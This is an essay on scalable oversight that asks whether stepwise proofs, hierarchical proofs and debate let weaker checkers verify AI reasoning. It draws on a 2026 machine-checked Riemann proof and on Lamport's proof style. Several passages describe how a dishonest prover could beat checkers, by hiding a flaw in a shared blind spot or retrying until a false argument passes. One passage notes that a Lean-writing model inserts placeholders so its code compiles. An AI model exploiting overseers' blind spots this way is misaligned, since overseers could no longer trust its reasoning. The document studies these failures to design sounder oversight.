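# Can breaking proofs into small steps let weaker overseers check AI reasoning?

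## What it takes for a weak checker to trust a strong reasoner

AI systems now produce reasoning that the people responsible for them could not have produced, and someone still has to decide whether to believe it. In AI safety research, scalable oversight means supervising a system well even where it outperforms its supervisors. One proposed approach, borrowed from mathematics, is to have the system write its argument as a series of small steps, which a weaker checker judges one at a time. This is appealing because most people can follow proofs they would never have found, but it is less clear how far the approach can extend.

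A case from November 2026 shows how large the problem can be. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, the company's AI model, and wrote in the announcement that after he steered the work to a promising setting, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He released the proof without a paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. The archive contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments, and Alpöge said openly that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He said an unpublished prose version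 ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that number a joke, and the true length is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could yet explain it from end to end. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein began a guide for human readers. The draft, linked in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. So mathematicians believed a theorem whose proof none of them understood. A week earlier, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the postdoctoral mathematician Benjamin Friedman had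 said that he believes results Lean has checked, and that doing so is basically an appeal to authority.

### Terms

The *prover* is the stronger party that produces the reasoning, and it may be mistaken or dishonest. The *overseer*, or checker, is the person, model or program that must accept or reject reasoning it could not have produced.

A checking procedure has *soundness* if it rejects false claims, however anyone argues for them, and *completeness* if it accepts true claims when the prover argues for them honestly. Either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, a checker that rejects everything is sound. Real checkers have both properties to a degree. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study of AI models trained to check reasoning, counts their errors step by step. A checker makes a soundness error when it accepts an incorrect step and a completeness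 error when it flags a correct one.

*Granularity* is how small the steps are. "The bound follows by standard estimates" can stand as one step or fill two pages.

*Factored cognition* means doing a large piece of thinking as many small tasks, each done by a worker who sees little of the whole. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, introduces the idea by asking what you could do in fifteen minutes with a hundred fast assistants as able as you, and then what you could do if each of them had a hundred assistants too. *Factored verification* divides up judging in the same way, with separate checkers each judging one step of an argument and a rule combining their verdicts. The name comes from George and Stuhlmüller's *Factored Verification* (2023), which used language models to split summaries of research papers into claims and check each claim against its source. In *debate*,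 two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, who may then need to rule only on the point they dispute.

A *proof assistant* is software, such as Lean, that checks statements and proofs written in a formal language by people or AI systems. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says such a proof must be checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. A small program inside the proof assistant, called the *kernel*, does this checking, so trusting the proof means trusting the kernel. Lean's reference kernel has roughly 8,000 lines. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, compare the arrangement to cryptography, where a small trusted verifier tests certificates from a prover it has no reason to trust. The search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable,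 because only the finished proof has to pass the check.

### Four conditions

Checking each step of an argument justifies trusting its conclusion only if the checker can judge every step, valid steps combine into a valid argument, the conclusion matches the claim the reader cares about, and the total work is feasible.

Judging a step takes little skill when there is a quick, mechanical test for it. Without one, judging the step may take as much skill as producing it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, argues that the tasks where AI is most tempting, such as unfamiliar problems and research-level argument, are the ones that lack such a test. Breaking an argument into steps may create tests, but it doesn't always. Putting an economist's claim that a tax deterred investment on its own line does not enable a layman to judge it. Balcan and colleagues assume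 in their model that a checker can judge each step from only the problem and the steps before it, but for arguments in ordinary language, whether a checker can do this is most of what is in doubt.

In Lean, valid steps combine into a valid proof. Once the library contains a theorem, anyone can use it without understanding its proof, because the kernel checks that they apply it correctly. In ordinary language, an argument can fail even when each step looks right on its own. If one checker saw only the premise that penguins are birds, and another saw only the premise that birds, as a rule, fly, both would approve, but the conclusion that penguins fly would still be false. Words also change meaning between steps, and a checker who sees only one step cannot notice a missing case or omitted evidence. Even when every step follows from the last, the reasoning may not make progress towards answering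 the problem, and the model in *Verify to Amplify* does not by itself certify that it does.

A weak checker also needs to know what the argument has proved. In a proof assistant, the top claim is a *formal statement*, the theorem as written in the system's own language, and it may differ from what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance but is trivially false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. At least no proof of that statement will compile. Misleading statements that can be proved do more damage. Lean assigns the value 0 to a derivative that does not exist, so its library can state a rule for the derivative of a power of x without conditions. Freer and Subramanian warn that using the rule where the derivative does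 not exist is formally valid but mathematically misleading. No kernel can catch this kind of error. In the Riemann case, the formal statement was already in Lean's library, where experts had vetted it, but many other cases lack this advantage.

The Riemann proof depends on 1,484,729 separate declarations, by Rubinstein's count. A person who spent one minute on each, which is unrealistically fast, would need about fourteen working years. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that an independently written kernel checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. But machine checking can require powerful hardware. The Xena post reports that compiling an earlier AI-written proof of 13 million lines required borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

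### Misses and false alarms

An argument that relies on all its steps can be no stronger than its weakest step. If you are certain of ninety-nine steps and 60% sure of the hundredth, you cannot be more than 60% sure that the argument holds. Several doubtful steps make it weaker still. George and Stuhlmüller multiply the probabilities of the separate claims, assuming for simplicity that the claims are independent. A summary of fifty claims, each 98% likely to be right, then has only a 36% chance of being entirely right.

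Suppose a false argument contains one bad step, and a checker misses a bad step with probability m. If the checker never rejects a good step, the false argument passes with probability m regardless of its length, so a dishonest reasoner can't improve its chances just by adding good steps.

It does hurt the honest prover. Let f be the rate at which the checker wrongly rejects good steps. If those mistakes are independent, a correct proof of n steps survives with probability (1 − f)^n:

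| Steps | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |

A proof the size of the Riemann proof would have a 90% chance of surviving the check only if the checker raised fewer than one false alarm in about fourteen million declarations. No human referee comes near that rate. Splitting each of a hundred steps into ten makes a thousand steps, so the finer version survives more often only if f, the false-alarm rate per step, falls at least tenfold.

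When the checker makes both kinds of error, the false argument must also get its good steps past the checker, so it passes with probability m(1 − f)^(n−1). The honest prover's chance of passing is (1 − f)/m times as high, regardless of the argument's length. If m = 20% and f = 1%, acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that the argument is correct by about five. Over a hundred steps, however, this checker rejects 93% of false arguments and 63% of correct ones, so rejection is only weak evidence that an argument is false.

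False alarms at this level are realistic. When George and Stuhlmüller checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand, they agreed with all of the "supported" verdicts but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. That 66% is the share of alarms that were right, which is a different quantity from f. The usual defence, that false alarms do little harm, is fair when the prover is honest. Balcan and colleagues point out that a system that accepts a bad step goes on to build on it, whereas after rejecting a good one it can often just ask for another attempt. But a dishonest prover gets the extra attempts too. If each try at a false argument has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of twenty tries will pass 64% of the time.

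### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

The natural way to compensate for an unreliable checker is to repeat the check. Suppose three checkers review every step and err independently, each missing 20% of bad steps (m = 20%) and rejecting 1% of correct ones (f = 1%). If any one of them can veto a step, a bad step gets through only 0.8% of the time, but a correct hundred-step proof survives 5% of the time, down from 37% with a single checker. With majority voting, a bad step gets through about 10% of the time and the correct proof survives 97% of the time. More voters improve both figures, so long as each is right more often than wrong on the step in question.

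All of this assumes that the checkers fail independently. Suppose instead that every checker misses the same tenth of flaws, and that each independently misses one in nine of the rest. A single checker still misses 20% of flaws, so testing checkers individually would not reveal the shared blind spot. Three checkers with vetoes would miss 10.1%, and a thousand would miss 10%.

Copies of one AI model are likely to share blind spots. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that models checking their own output cannot detect the errors they make consistently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that using AI to verify AI can make measured oversight look stable while actual oversight falls, because the model doing the work and the model checking it fail on the same things. Having different people write kernels in different programming languages is meant to make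 the kernels independent, and it probably helps a good deal, though they still implement the same logic.

When a prover is dishonest, a checker's average accuracy matters much less than its worst miss rate on any step the prover is free to write. For example, a checker might miss 2% of flaws in ordinary steps but 60% in changes of variable, which make up a twentieth of the argument. If the prover makes only honest mistakes, spread evenly across the steps, a flaw gets through about 5% of the time. A dishonest prover who knows the checker's weakness will put the flaw in a change of variable, where it gets through 60% of the time. Repeating the check doesn't help if the flawed step lies in a blind spot that all the checkers share.

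A prover can exploit a checker's weaknesses without intending to. Freer and Subramanian observe that even when a language model working in Lean isn't trying to deceive anyone, it will find workarounds that make its code compile, such as a placeholder for a missing proof. Any process that keeps trying until the checker accepts its output will tend to find the checker's weakest points.

### Kinds of evidence

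Theory can establish what a checker with given powers could achieve against the worst possible prover, but not whether real people or models have those powers. Theoretical work on debate addresses when a judge needs to examine only one path through an argument. Experiments with people come closest to measuring m and f directly, usually on short tasks with known answers. Experiments with models allow far more trials, and researchers can train a prover against its checker, which is the closest available approximation to a worst-case test.

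Mathematics has a longer record, which includes the hierarchical proofs that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed, in which every step has its own justification, and errors that survived years of expert reading. Such histories show how checking fails in practice, but they leave out errors nobody has found. Audits of the machine-checked AI proofs of 2026 examine provers that did surpass their overseers. Since a correct kernel settles whether the steps are valid and add up, these audits mostly help show whether the formal statements mean what was intended and how much work the process takes. Most of what people will want AI to reason about has no formal statement, so only direct tests on such questions can show whether breaking arguments into small steps helps there too.

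## Hierarchical proofs and what their users report

Lamport proposed hierarchical proofs because he kept losing track of his own proofs. He works on concurrent algorithms, in which several processes run at once and can interfere with one another. Proofs about these algorithms are rarely deep, but they have many details, and forgetting one condition can mean a serious bug. In his note on the paper that followed, he recalls that when he wrote them as mathematicians do, as a string of lemmas in mixed prose and formulas, he could no longer tell what he had proved. Programmers handle complexity by nesting, so he nested his proofs. The result is a *structured proof*, a tree of named steps, each with its own stated justification or subproof. He recommended the style to mathematicians generally in *How to Write a Proof* (Lamport, 1993) and, after twenty years of use, revised it in *How to Write a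 21st Century Proof* (Lamport, 2011).

### A four-sentence proof, taken apart

The 2011 paper takes its example from Michael Spivak's *Calculus*, a textbook known for its rigour. The example is a corollary stating that if the derivative f′ of a function f is positive throughout an interval, then f increases on that interval. Spivak's proof starts by taking two points a and b in the interval, with a < b. By the Mean Value Theorem, which he leaves the reader to recall, there is some x between them where f′(x) equals (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a), the average slope of f from a to b. Since f′(x) is positive, so is that fraction, and since b − a is also positive, f(b) is greater than f(a).

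Lamport first numbers the assertions and asks for a justification of each:

| Step | Claim | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let a and b be points of the interval, a < b | ??? |
| 2 | For some x between a and b, f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) | Step 1, the corollary's hypothesis, the Mean Value Theorem |
| 3 | f′ is positive everywhere between a and b | The hypothesis, step 1 |
| 4 | (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) > 0 | Steps 2 and 3 |
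| 5 | f(b) > f(a) | Step 4, and b − a > 0 by step 1 |

Step 1 chooses two points without showing that they exist, and it can't show this because Spivak's definition of an interval allows a single point or none at all. A mathematician will see that this does no harm, but only after reading to the end and working out why the points were chosen. The proof also stops at f(b) > f(a) without explaining why that establishes the corollary.

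One change fixes both problems. Step 1 should say that *it suffices to assume* that a and b are points of the interval with a < b, and to prove f(b) > f(a). This follows from the definition of an increasing function, and if the interval doesn't contain two points, there is nothing to prove. The last step then becomes "Q.E.D.", which in Lamport's notation stands for the statement being proved, here the corollary. Every proof in his style ends with a Q.E.D. step, including the proof of each substep, so the writer always has to explain how the steps together prove the goal.

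Step 2 still has a gap. Lamport advises writers to imagine a curious child beside them who asks "why?" after every assertion. The Mean Value Theorem applies only if f is continuous from a to b, endpoints included, and the proof never mentions continuity. A theorem 36 pages earlier in Spivak's book supplies it. Lamport gives step 2 a small proof of its own:

| Step | Claim | Justification |
|---|---|---|
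| 1 | It suffices to assume (1.1) that a and b are in the interval and (1.2) that a < b, and to prove f(b) > f(a) | Definition of an increasing function |
| 2 | For some x between a and b, f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) | Steps 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 2.1 | f is differentiable from a to b, endpoints included | Assumption 1.1, the hypothesis |
| 2.2 | f is continuous there | Step 2.1, the earlier theorem |
| 2.3 | Q.E.D. (for step 2) | Steps 2.1 and 2.2, the Mean Value Theorem |
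| 3 | f′ is positive everywhere between a and b | The hypothesis, assumption 1.1 |
| 4 | (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) > 0 | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Q.E.D. (for the corollary) | Assumption 1.2 and step 4 give f(b) > f(a), which is enough by step 1 |

Adding detail to a prose proof makes the main argument harder to follow. In a hierarchical proof, a reader who already believes a step can skip its substeps, or hide them when reading on a screen.

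### What a step may cite

The assumptions in step 1 hold for the rest of the proof, but writers often need an assumption for only part of it. Lamport's ASSUME/PROVE step has its own assumptions and goal, and the assumptions hold only inside that step's proof. Outside it, the writer may use only the result that the assumptions imply the goal. A proof by cases uses such steps. For example, one step assumes n ≥ 0 and proves the goal, another assumes n < 0 and proves the same goal, and the Q.E.D. step has to show that the two cases cover every possibility. Whoever checks the Q.E.D. step therefore has to ask whether a case is missing.

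A result proved under a temporary assumption may be false without it, so a proof step can't safely cite every earlier line. For example, a writer may prove in the case n ≥ 0 that n has a real square root, which is false when n < 0. Lamport therefore lets a step cite earlier steps in its own subproof and earlier neighbours of each step that contains it, but nothing inside a subproof it isn't part of. Step 3.3.4 may cite steps 3.3.1 to 3.3.3, 3.1, 3.2, 1 and 2, along with any assumptions in force. In the Spivak proof, step 4 may cite step 2 but not step 2.2.

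Because of this rule, a checker can judge a step without reading the rest of the proof. *Making Math More Rigorous* (Lamport, 2022) describes each point in a proof as having a current goal and a set of usable facts. The checker only has to decide whether the goal follows from those facts. The facts need checking too, but someone else can do that. The set of usable facts also stays small. If a proof has ten top-level steps and each step is broken into ten more, down to a fourth level, there are 10,000 steps at the bottom, but each can cite at most 36 earlier steps, nine from each level.

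The checker also needs the definitions and outside theorems that a step relies on. Nobody can judge step 2.3 without knowing what the Mean Value Theorem requires. The checker must also refuse to fill gaps, which people find hard. Step 2.1 cites the fact that a and b are in the interval, but it also needs every point between them to be in the interval. Most readers will supply that fact without noticing.

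TLA+, a formal language Lamport designed for describing computer systems, includes his proof style. Its proof system, TLAPS, turns each lowest-level step into a separate problem for automatic provers, which can use only the facts and definitions that the writer has made available. *TLA+ Proofs* (Cousineau, Doligez and colleagues, 2012) shows TLAPS rejecting an easy step because the writer had cited a definition but not the two further definitions it uses.

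They also describe an incident that shows how independent the steps are in practice. Lamport had spent several weeks, spread over some months, on a machine-checked proof about a fault-tolerant algorithm when he found he had to change the algorithm. He redid the proof in a day and a half, partly because TLAPS had already proved about three quarters of the new version's obligations. One typical proof of this kind has 1,100 lines and 100 steps with subproofs, and each of those steps would be a lemma in an ordinary paper.

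### What writers and readers report

Most of the evidence that the style catches errors is Lamport's own testimony. In the early 1970s he wanted to teach the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, which says that if each of two sets matches one-to-one with part of the other, then the two sets match one-to-one. He took a half-page proof from John Kelley's *General Topology* and began expanding it for his students. Five pages in, he realised that the proof was wrong. About twenty years later he wanted a convincing but incorrect proof for a lecture and went back to Kelley's. He reread it several times without finding the error, then found it within minutes when he started rewriting the proof in structured form.

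Lamport first found the same error without a structured proof, by spelling out the details. He found it much faster the second time, with one, but by then he had reason to think there was an error to find. A mathematician later wrote to him that he had looked for the error by writing a structured proof and failed. When Lamport asked to see the attempt, the mathematician began typing up his handwritten version and, after hours of work, found what he believed was the fundamental error. Lamport concludes that structured proofs make it possible to eliminate errors, "not inevitable".

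Lamport's work with the computer scientist Martín Abadi is better evidence, because they weren't looking for a known error. Abadi had already written conventional proofs that convinced both of them. When they rewrote these as structured proofs, they found serious mistakes in almost every one, though the theorems were true. In their next project, they repeatedly sketched a convincing proof on the blackboard, tried to write it in structured form, and discovered that the conjecture was false. But they also added detail and took a second look when they changed the format, and any of the three could have exposed the mistakes. Lamport himself says that most errors come from stopping at too high a level. His rule is to expand a proof until the lowest statements are obvious, and then go down one more level.

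Fewer readers than writers have reported on their experience with structured proofs. One referee called the long structured proofs in a paper of Lamport's "very tedious" and complained that they didn't separate routine manipulations from surprising ones. The editor then learned that none of the original reviewers had read the proofs, and found another referee who would. That referee thought the structure was very helpful when read from the top down, and possibly the only way to make long proofs both detailed and readable. The two disagreed partly because only one of them had read the proofs. Lamport had already noticed in 1993 that readers who check for errors liked the style much more than readers who skim. This is encouraging, since an overseer checks for errors, but we can't tell from either referee's opinion whether the format helped anyone catch a mistake.

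### What machines found in hand-written hierarchical proofs

Machine checks can find errors that careful writers missed. *Disk Paxos* (Gafni and Lamport, 2000) presented an algorithm that keeps a group of computers in agreement even when some of them, or some of their disks, fail. Its hand proofs were structured and quite detailed. A couple of years later, Mauro Jaskelioff encoded them in Isabelle, a proof assistant, and found about a dozen small errors by Lamport's count, although the algorithm was correct. In *Proving the Correctness of Disk Paxos in Isabelle/HOL* (latest version 2026), Jaskelioff and Merz describe the problems as omissions and report "no outright errors".

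They describe two of the omissions. The proof picks the block with the highest number from a set, but they had never stated that the set was finite, and an infinite set may have no highest member. An earlier, partial check with a different program had missed this because its encoding assumed that all sets were finite. The other omission was two assumptions that a lemma needed but didn't list. Naming and citing every fact is supposed to prevent this, but they still missed it, probably because they knew the assumptions were true.

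Peter Ladkin had a similar experience with a different algorithm, lazy caching. He spent months on a rigorous hand proof in TLA, the logic on which TLA+ is based, and in 1995 took it to a colleague who had an automatic prover. In *Bursting the formal methods bubble*, Ladkin (2017) recalls that thirteen of the proof's fourteen clauses passed in a couple of hours. The fourteenth was faulty, and passed the next day after he fixed it. Ladkin doesn't say how he laid out the proof, though *A Lazy Caching Proof in TLA* uses the hierarchical style. People who write hierarchical proofs seem to expect such errors. In *A TLA Solution to the RPC-Memory Specification Problem*, Abadi, Lamport and Merz (1996) call the hierarchical method the most reliable they know for hand proofs, but add that in their own "minor errors undoubtedly remain".

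Even the Spivak proof needed an extra step before TLAPS could check it. The checked version, in Lamport's 2011 paper, adds a step stating that the interval contains everything between a and b. Lamport had noticed this fact while writing the informal proof and left open whether to mention it. The formal version also assumes five simple facts about real numbers without proof. These assumptions are harmless here, but *Verifying Safety Properties With the TLA+ Proof System* (2010) warns that it is easy to make a mistake when writing down an "obviously true" assumption.

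Lamport found an instructive error in a proof he had written for machine checking from the start. He believed that a well-known algorithm by Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov, which tolerates malicious computers, was a version of a simpler algorithm called Paxos, meaning that everything it did corresponded to something Paxos allowed. He wrote almost the whole proof, and TLAPS checked it. Then he found that one of the last steps could not be proved, because the claim was false. Anyone who had sampled the finished steps would have found nothing wrong. In *Byzantizing Paxos by Refinement*, Lamport (2011) isn't sure that a careful hierarchical hand proof would have exposed the error, but is quite sure that an ordinary prose proof would not have.

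### No comparison group

Machine checking found mostly small errors in the finished hand proofs. The proofs' structure may not be the only reason, because Gafni and Lamport's algorithm had also been through a model checker, a program that tries every possible state of a small version of a system. TLA+ users routinely run one before starting a proof because it catches many errors quickly.

To isolate the effect of structure, one would need to know how many errors similar authors leave in prose proofs after similar effort. Lamport often says that about a third of published mathematics papers contain errors, but nobody has a matching figure for structured proofs. *Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019) traces his figure to the algebraist George Bergman, who carefully reviewed 84 papers. By Lamport's reading, 28 of the reviews report an error and 11 report an incorrect result. Lamport warns that the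 papers came from Bergman's own field and that deciding what counts as an error took judgement. He also corrects his earlier talks, in which he had said that a third of papers contain false theorems.

Two of Lamport's own proofs allow a rough comparison. In the 1980s, before he adopted the style, he published a proof about keeping computers' clocks synchronised. Aagaard (1994), in *Errors in published proofs*, reports that when John Rushby and Friedrich von Henke checked it by machine, they found errors in four of its five lemmas and in the main theorem. That is much worse than the dozen small errors in the later Disk Paxos proof. But the algorithms, co-authors and proof systems were all different, and Lamport had many more years of practice by then, so these two proofs can't show whether the style made the difference.

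The testimony is also biased, and collecting more of it wouldn't remove the bias. People who tried the style and gave it up have little reason to write about it, while Lamport has promoted it for decades. He acknowledged in an early abstract, *Computer-Hindered Verification (Humans Can Do It Too)*, that "We do not know how reliable such proofs can be."

These reports are also limited as evidence about AI oversight, because nearly all of them come from experts looking for mistakes in their own work or in a textbook, and nobody was trying to hide one. They are evidence that writing out small steps helps an honest prover, but they don't measure how often a weaker reader accepts a bad step or rejects a good one. To measure that, researchers would have to show comparable readers the same arguments, some of them flawed, in both formats. The closest existing comparisons are classroom tests of structured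 proofs, a related format developed by the mathematics educator Uri Leron.

### Objections, and a forecast that failed

Lamport lists three common objections to structured proofs and dismisses them all as emotional. The first is that structured proofs are too complicated. He replies that rigour means filling in missing details, which makes any proof longer, and that putting the numbered steps back into prose would not make them simpler. The second is that they don't explain why a result is true. He answers that prose proofs seldom do either, and that a writer can put a short informal sketch before the proof of any step. The third is that a proof should be great literature, which he calls nonsense because the beauty of a proof lies in its logic.

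The second objection deserves more attention than he gives it. He conceded in his 1993 paper that structured proofs "do not seem ideal" for readers who want the important ideas without the details. An overseer can judge whether each step follows without knowing those ideas, but they matter more when she is deciding which steps are most likely to contain a mistake, or whether the theorem is the one she needed.

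Scientific American's *Computer Scientist Tells Mathematicians How To Write Proofs* reports that after Lamport gave a talk in Heidelberg, some mathematicians also thought his method might suit simple proofs in teaching but couldn't work for complicated research. But Lamport has used it for almost every proof longer than about ten lines that he has published since 1991. Many of those proofs were about algorithms, where the difficulty lies in the number of details, so his record is weaker evidence about proofs whose difficulty lies in one new idea.

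Lamport was wrong about how soon formal proofs would arrive. In 2011 he wrote that mathematicians would not write completely formal proofs in the next twenty years, and that machine-checked proofs would take decades to become as easy to write as careful informal ones. In 2022 he still expected routine machine-checked proofs to be practical in only a few situations for another couple of decades. Less than five years later, Alpöge released the Riemann proof in Lean without a paper. Language models now also write hierarchical TLA+ proofs, including the one printed in *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025). Lamport was thinking of the work a mathematician would have to do to learn a formal language and write in it, and AI systems can now do much of that work.

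Lamport offered structured proofs, written by hand, as a middle way between prose, which is easy to get wrong, and machine checking, which took too much effort. An overseer has less need of a middle way when a model can produce a formal proof. Structured proofs remain relevant to arguments that no one can yet state formally, where a person or another model still has to judge whether each step follows.

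## Theory: how debate lets a judge check one path through a proof

A structured proof shows what each step may rely on, but someone still has to check every step. Debate avoids most of that work by adding an opponent who wins by exposing an error. One bad step is enough to invalidate a proof, so the judge only has to check the step the opponent points to. If that step is sound, the judge accepts the whole proof without reading the rest.

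### The halving argument

Suppose Alice says that a long calculation gives a certain result, and Bob says it doesn't. They agree on where the calculation starts and on the rules for each step. Its *state* at any moment is whatever one needs to know to carry on from there, like the position in a game of chess. Alice commits to a transcript of T steps, and the dispute goes as follows:

1. Alice reveals the state halfway through.
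2. Bob says which half contains an error.
3. They do the same with that half, and keep going until one step is left.
4. The judge checks whether the rules lead from the state before that step to the state after it. If they do, Alice wins.

If Alice's result is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, because either her midpoint doesn't follow from the start or the result doesn't follow from her midpoint. The same reasoning applies to the half Bob picks, so he can follow the error down to a single bad step. If Alice's result is right and her transcript is accurate, the last step will pass whichever halves Bob picks.

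If the calculation has 17 million steps, as many as the Riemann proof has lines, about 16,600 are left after ten rounds, about 16 after twenty, and one after twenty-five. Twenty-four rounds are not quite enough, because 2^24 is about 16.8 million. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, the paper that proposed training AI systems this way, use the example of counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16. Suppose Alice claims there are seven:

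| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not |

The judge checks that each split adds up and then tests a single number. Since 9 is 3 × 3, Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime in another range, but her counts have to add up, so it must appear in some range. Outside AI, a verifier in *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) uses the same search to find the first point where two parties' blockchain records differ.

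If the judge can look up any part of the transcript, Bob can skip the rounds and name the bad step directly. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits the judge must then read. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't match its inputs. With 17 million gates, the judge reads 25 bits to identify the gate and three more for its output and two inputs. No method can do much better, because a judge must read at least log2 n bits whenever the answer depends on all n bits of the question. However, the debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power, and the count doesn't reflect how hard each bit is to judge.

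Naming the step also suits proofs better than halving does. The state of a half-finished proof includes every earlier result that a later step might use, which could be too much to read. To check one named step, the judge needs only the earlier steps that step cites, and Lamport's citation rule keeps the number of citations small.

### Interactive proofs, and why human judgement breaks them

Debate grew out of the theory of *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who has much more and may be lying. The verifier chooses some of its questions at random. It always accepts a true claim from an honest prover (perfect completeness), and repeating the session makes the chance of accepting a false claim as small as one likes (soundness). For example, a liar who fools the verifier in one session half the time will fool it in twenty independent sessions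 about once in a million tries.

In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier can check answers to every problem in PSPACE with the help of one untrusted prover. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, though solving them may take an astronomically long time. The verifier's running time also grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. The proof turns the prover's claims into claims about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so a verifier that compares them at a random point out of a million has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the difference.

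This trick needs the rules of the calculation written as a formula, and nobody has a formula for human judgement. Theorists model it as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how. You can ask a lawyer whether clause 12 of a contract is fair, but you can't ask for her verdict at a random point between clauses 12 and 13. Shamir's theorem can fail when the calculation consults an oracle. The halving argument still works because it doesn't matter how the oracle reaches its answers, and the judge consults it at most once, about the last disputed step.

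### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, two AI agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge, who picks the winner. In their example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each agent picks the reply it expects to win with, so the debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments and skips the rest, such as those about beaches and weather.

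Their theorem replaces the human with a fast algorithm. Alone, the algorithm can handle only problems it can solve quickly. If one agent gives it a written argument to check, it can handle the class NP, problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Each further reply lets it handle more problems, and if the number of replies can grow with the length of the question, perfect play on both sides gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's result, this one still holds when an oracle is added. The three authors call the theorem only an analogy, and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

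"AI safety via debate" rests its proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This follows from the theorem if the players are perfect and the judge is suitable. The paper says that whether it holds for people and trained models is an empirical question. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that could identify 59.4% of handwritten digits from six random pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The truth won more often when the liar had to state its claim in advance (88.9% of images) than when it could adapt its claim to the pixels already revealed (74.4%).

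Irving and colleagues also consider a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 contains the first mistake. The debaters argue until they reach an inference so simple that the judge can check its form without knowing the terms. For example, if forgetful functors are unique and left adjoints are unique, then the left adjoint of a forgetful functor is unique. The debater who challenged the lemma can't retreat by rejecting earlier statements one after another, because he has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, and wondered whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

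### Making honesty affordable

The 2018 theorem puts no limit on what the debaters can compute. A debate about how many primes lie below 10^100 would take only 333 rounds, but Alice would have to know the answer. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 10^50 operations. If honesty requires calculations that no real system can do, a liar might do better.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, address this by limiting only the honest side. In their protocols, the honest debater wins after doing little more work than carrying out the calculation once, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The judge does far less than either:

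| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements in one debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | At most 1 |
| Naming one step | T log T | l log T | At most 1 |
| Noisy judgements | K²T log T | K² + l log T | A constant times K² |

T is the number of steps, S is the memory the calculation uses, and l is the length of a question to the human. K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in the judgements. The times leave out constant factors.

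The second and third protocols also use *cross-examination*, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't see one another's answers. This is easy with language models, since one can run the same model again with the earlier messages removed.

The method works only if a person, given enough time, could read the whole transcript and judge it. It replaces a very long human review with a short one, and doesn't cover reasoning that people couldn't check even in principle. The debaters must also be able to predict how people would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both requirements as limitations they would like to relax. People judge steps only during training. Once the system is in use, the first model's answer stands unless the second objects.

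### Noisy judgements

People may disagree on a question, and one person may answer it differently on different days. The 2023 paper handles this by treating each judgement as a probability. In its example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study, predicting that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the other model objects, human raters look at the study. The first model wins if the share of raters who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

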